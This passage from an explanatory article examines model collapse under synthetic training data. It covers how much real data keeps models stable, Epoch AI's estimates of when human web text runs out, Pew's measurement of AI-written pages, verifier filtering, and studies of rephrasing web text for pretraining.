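The floor formula somewhat underestimates the error under accumulation. In the second generation, half of the data is synthetic and the mismatch is 0.1, so the formula predicts an error of about 0.07, but the actual error is 0.125. The formula assumes that the mistakes in the synthetic data are unrelated to the noise in the real data. Under accumulation, the first model learned its mistakes from the same real data that later models also train on, so mixing the two kinds of data cannot cancel them.

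### How much real data is enough

An early result by Bertrand and colleagues was that models stay stable as long as real data make up a large enough share of each training set. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. The result also assumes that the first model is good and that each later model starts from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading developer that trains its models this way.

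The regression formula suggests that no single ratio is right. Let E be the test error from the real data alone. Adding synthetic data until they make up a share p of the total cuts the sampling error by pE and adds a mismatch error of p²c². The addition helps only if p is less than E/c², and it helps most at half that share. With E = 0.1 and c² = 0.2, synthetic data help up to a share of 50%. With ten times as much real data, E is about 0.01 and the limit drops to 5%. (This calculation assumes that the mismatch is small compared with the noise in the labels.)

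Kazdan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on different mixtures of real and synthetic instructions. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand synthetic ones lowered the test loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it. Some purely real data sets beat mixtures that contained ten times as many real examples. The number and the share of real examples both affected test loss, but the number explained more of the variation, 59% compared with 34%. The experiment covered a single round of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how the best mixture would change over generations.

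Over several generations, the outcome depends heavily on whether the real data are new. Alemohammad and colleagues found that quality and diversity did not decline when each generation received enough fresh real data. Dohmatob and colleagues reach a similar result for regression when each round's model generates the synthetic data for the next. With a fixed synthetic share p, each round multiplies the inherited mismatch by p², so the floor gradually disappears. At a share of 50%, the mismatch falls by three quarters per round. At 99%, it takes about 34 rounds to halve, and the error eventually settles at about 50 times what an equally large, purely real data set would give. Turgeman and Tirer's finding that any fixed percentage of new real data is enough for convergence is therefore true, but it gives little indication of how fast convergence happens.

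Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments gave worse results than this formula predicts. When half the data are real, the formula gives a final error 1.33 times that of an all-real data set of the same size, compared with 2 times for the real half alone. In the experiments, repeated mixing did worse than the real half alone. Reusing the same real data in every round would explain this, because the noise in those data would never average out. By the same reasoning as above, the final error would then be about 2.67 times the all-real figure.

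Changing the order of training can also avoid the floor. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) study stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights a little after each example or small batch, in a version that uses each example once. If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, some updates pull the weights towards the real rule and others towards the synthetic one. The weights end up between the two, and Li and Zou prove that a floor proportional to p² times the mismatch remains. If the model trains on all the synthetic examples first, they affect only the starting point for training on the real ones, and enough real examples then erase the resulting error.

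Two-stage training beats training on the real data alone when the synthetic stage moves the model closer to the truth in the directions that the real stage is slow to correct. The final error still depends on the number of real examples, so synthetic data can replace only some of the real data. Li and Zou assume a linear model, the same input distribution for real and synthetic data, and a single synthetic source with its own fixed labelling rule. The method also requires developers to know which examples are synthetic, which is often impossible with text from the web.

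## What the result says about running out of training data

Whether error keeps falling or only stays bounded matters most to developers who have no more human text to add. Language models improve as developers increase model size and training data together, but the largest training sets have been growing faster than the web. The data wall is the expected point at which the supply of useful human-made text limits further scaling.

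### When human text might run out

In *Will we run out of data?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the supply of text on the web. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, that would be about 440 trillion tokens. Their central estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion.

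Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted this figure for quality and repetition. They judged that developers can train on only 10% to 40% of web text without hurting performance. But training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. The adjusted stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold per year. On that trend they would match the stock in size in about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train a small model on more text than is optimal for the compute, because small models are cheaper to run. If developers used five times the optimal ratio of text to model size, the stock would run out sooner, by 2027.

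In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They later raised their estimate of the stock because other researchers had found that well-filtered web text can outperform curated collections and that repeating data does little harm. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, kept the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. According to the report, human text could still run out before 2030, but data as a whole will not if either synthetic data or images and video prove useful enough.

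"There is a serious bottleneck here," Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, said in Fortune (2024). But the team did not expect progress to stop when the data ran out. Developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed data set, which might allow another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. The team also expected developers to find other data and more efficient methods.

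### Contamination and substitution

Pessimists about training data argue that AI text on the web will spoil future models and that synthetic text cannot make up for a shortage of human text.

Schaeffer and colleagues quote two press warnings about contamination. Rao wrote in *Scientific American* in 2023 that AI text, even in small quantities, "eventually becomes poisonous to the model being trained". Seetharaman reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that people regard training on AI text as "the computer-science version of inbreeding".

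The accumulation result counters this claim if developers keep the old data and their models' errors mostly average out. Keeping the data is easy. Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, has snapshots going back to 2008, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading labs already hold large collections of human text. But an archive does not cover events or usage that came after it, and the theorem assumes that the real distribution never changes, so developers still have to find new human text among the AI text.

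The result does not establish that synthetic text can substitute for human text. In the regression example, each block of synthetic data raised the error slightly. A better fitting method would not prevent this, because a model's samples contain only what the model has already learned from the real data, plus random noise. The samples can help a model that has not yet made full use of its data, but new information about the world has to come from elsewhere, such as a test that rejects wrong answers or a generator that learned from other data.

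Researchers who cite the result when discussing the data wall don't claim that it fully solves the problem. Villalobos and colleagues cite it to support the claim that mixing human and synthetic data can reduce the risks of collapse. They call synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the bottleneck, but mainly because of its potential scale and its success in areas where answers are easy to check. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which describes a data-generation tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA, cites Villalobos and colleagues on the scarcity of human text and the accumulation paper on the need to ground synthetic data in real data.

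Schaeffer, a co-author of the accumulation paper, is more hopeful. He and his colleagues write that synthetic data "could potentially remove what some researchers describe as a data bottleneck", though it might alter scaling laws, which describe how test error falls as data grow. Suppose the reducible part of the error is proportional to D^(−β) for D tokens. Halving it takes about ten times as much data if β = 0.3 and about a hundred times as much if β = 0.15. If synthetic data lowered β in this way, it could provide an unlimited supply of tokens, but each further improvement would require many more of them.

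In its analysis of whether scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI lists collapse first among the problems with synthetic data and says it is unclear whether quality checks will be enough to prevent it, "although there are promising signs". It expected synthetic data to help but left them out of its projections because the evidence was mixed. The Living Library, summarising a recent AI Index report, likewise says synthetic data have not yet proved a full substitute for real data, particularly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

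### How much of the web AI has written

The best recent measurement of contamination comes from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

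The 35% figure is less certain as a measure of the whole web. According to Pew Research Center's published methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably mostly by mistake. Both figures count pages rather than tokens and include human writing that AI has substantially edited.

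In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 9.4% of .com pages, up from 5.5% a year earlier, but on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer can therefore avoid much of the AI writing by favouring certain kinds of site.

These shares are well below those in the accumulation experiments, where half of the training data was synthetic by the second generation. Under strong model collapse, the floor on the error is also low at these shares. It is 1% of the mismatch when 10% of the data is synthetic, and about 12% when 35% is. Unless AI text is badly wrong, the theory predicts serious damage only if the web becomes far more synthetic.

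### Checking synthetic data

Greco and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues' *Beyond Model Collapse* on the need to verify synthetic data. Verification can add information even when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose that a share q of a model's answers is correct, and that a verifier accepts a fraction a of the correct answers and b of the wrong ones. The odds of a correct answer in the filtered data are then

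q/(1 − q) × a/b.

If 20% of the answers are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the wrong ones, the filtered data are 69% correct. If it accepts both kinds equally often, the filtered data are still only 20% correct. The new information comes entirely from the verifier's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Developers can run code against tests and check the steps of a mathematical solution, so they can generate a lot of useful training data from a small amount of human data. *AI in 2030* estimates that the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made checkable problems to generate trillions of tokens for its reasoning training. Ordinary prose has no such test. Developers can ask another language model to judge the text, but Epoch AI warns that improvements may level off when the judge is unreliable.

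Generating better data also takes compute. Epoch AI considers training a new model with ten times the compute used to train the model that generates its data. It assumes that the older model can match the new one's expected quality by reasoning step by step, which takes ten times the usual compute for generation. If the older model has N parameters, it needs about 2N operations to generate each token, or 20N with reasoning. The new model has about 3.2N parameters, and training it takes about six operations per parameter per token, or about 19N operations per token. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on them, which doubles the total. Epoch AI calls this estimate very speculative.

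### Rephrasing human text

Developers can also have a model rewrite human documents more clearly or in more varied forms, so that the facts still come from people. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens each. Their real data were unfiltered web pages. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters rewrote some of these pages as clear prose or as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters based on keywords from the pages.

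At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. If web text alone needed 100 billion tokens, the mixture would need 10 to 20 billion, including 7 to 13 billion of unaltered web text. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. In a finer search over mixtures, the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%.

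Kang and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited data and unlimited model size. This estimate was lower for nearly every mixture than for web text alone, whereas strong model collapse would predict a higher one. The likely reason is that the theorem assumes real data matches the test data perfectly. Here the test data consisted of Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text. Unfiltered web pages match these imperfectly too, and mixing two sources with different flaws can give a lower loss than using either one alone.

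A well-filtered web data set is a harder standard to beat. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used one in experiments for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The best existing web data set scored 13.77. Rephrased text gave these scores, depending on its format:

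| Format of the rephrased text | Rephrased text only | Half rephrased, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding web text helped in every case. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat the web data set. The best shares were 60% to 80%, about twice what Kang and colleagues recommend. The gap may exist because the two teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict natural text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of short questions that resemble the rephrased formats. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing this resemblance with better data in general. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the table format scored 7.66 and the web data set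 scored 9.25.

In their most relevant result for the data wall, models trained on poor web text scored 8.83 and models trained on good web text scored 11.82. When the team rewrote the poor text as tutorials and mixed it equally with the good text, the score was 12.99. Villalobos and colleagues exclude at least 60% of web text as unusable, so rephrasing could considerably enlarge the stock of usable text if this result holds at scale.

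Larger generators did not reliably produce better data in either study, and variety mattered more. When Niklaus and colleagues asked a Qwen 3 model for maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Models trained on its data performed worse than those trained on the more varied output of a similar-sized model that followed the instructions less reliably. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that varied generation methods are critical for continued gains with trillions of training tokens. Datology AI, the company behind it, advertises training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

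Kang et al. and Niklaus et al. each trained for only one round, so their results provide little evidence about repeated rephrasing. Their main comparisons also keep the total number of tokens fixed, so synthetic text displaces web text. A developer who has run out of new human text must choose between repeating the text they have and adding rephrased versions of it. A direct test of substitution would compare those two options.

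### Progress in 2026

Leading models kept improving through 2026 while the AI-written share of the web grew. This is strong evidence against the claim that small amounts of AI text soon ruin a model. Contamination may still do harm, because a model can be better than its predecessor but worse than it would have been with cleaner data. Average scores could also rise while models get worse on rare kinds of text.

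The models' progress also doesn't show that accumulation protected them, because developers were using more compute, filtering their data and training models on problems with checkable answers at the same time. Separating these causes would require training two otherwise identical models, one on the web as it is and one with human pages in place of the AI-written ones.
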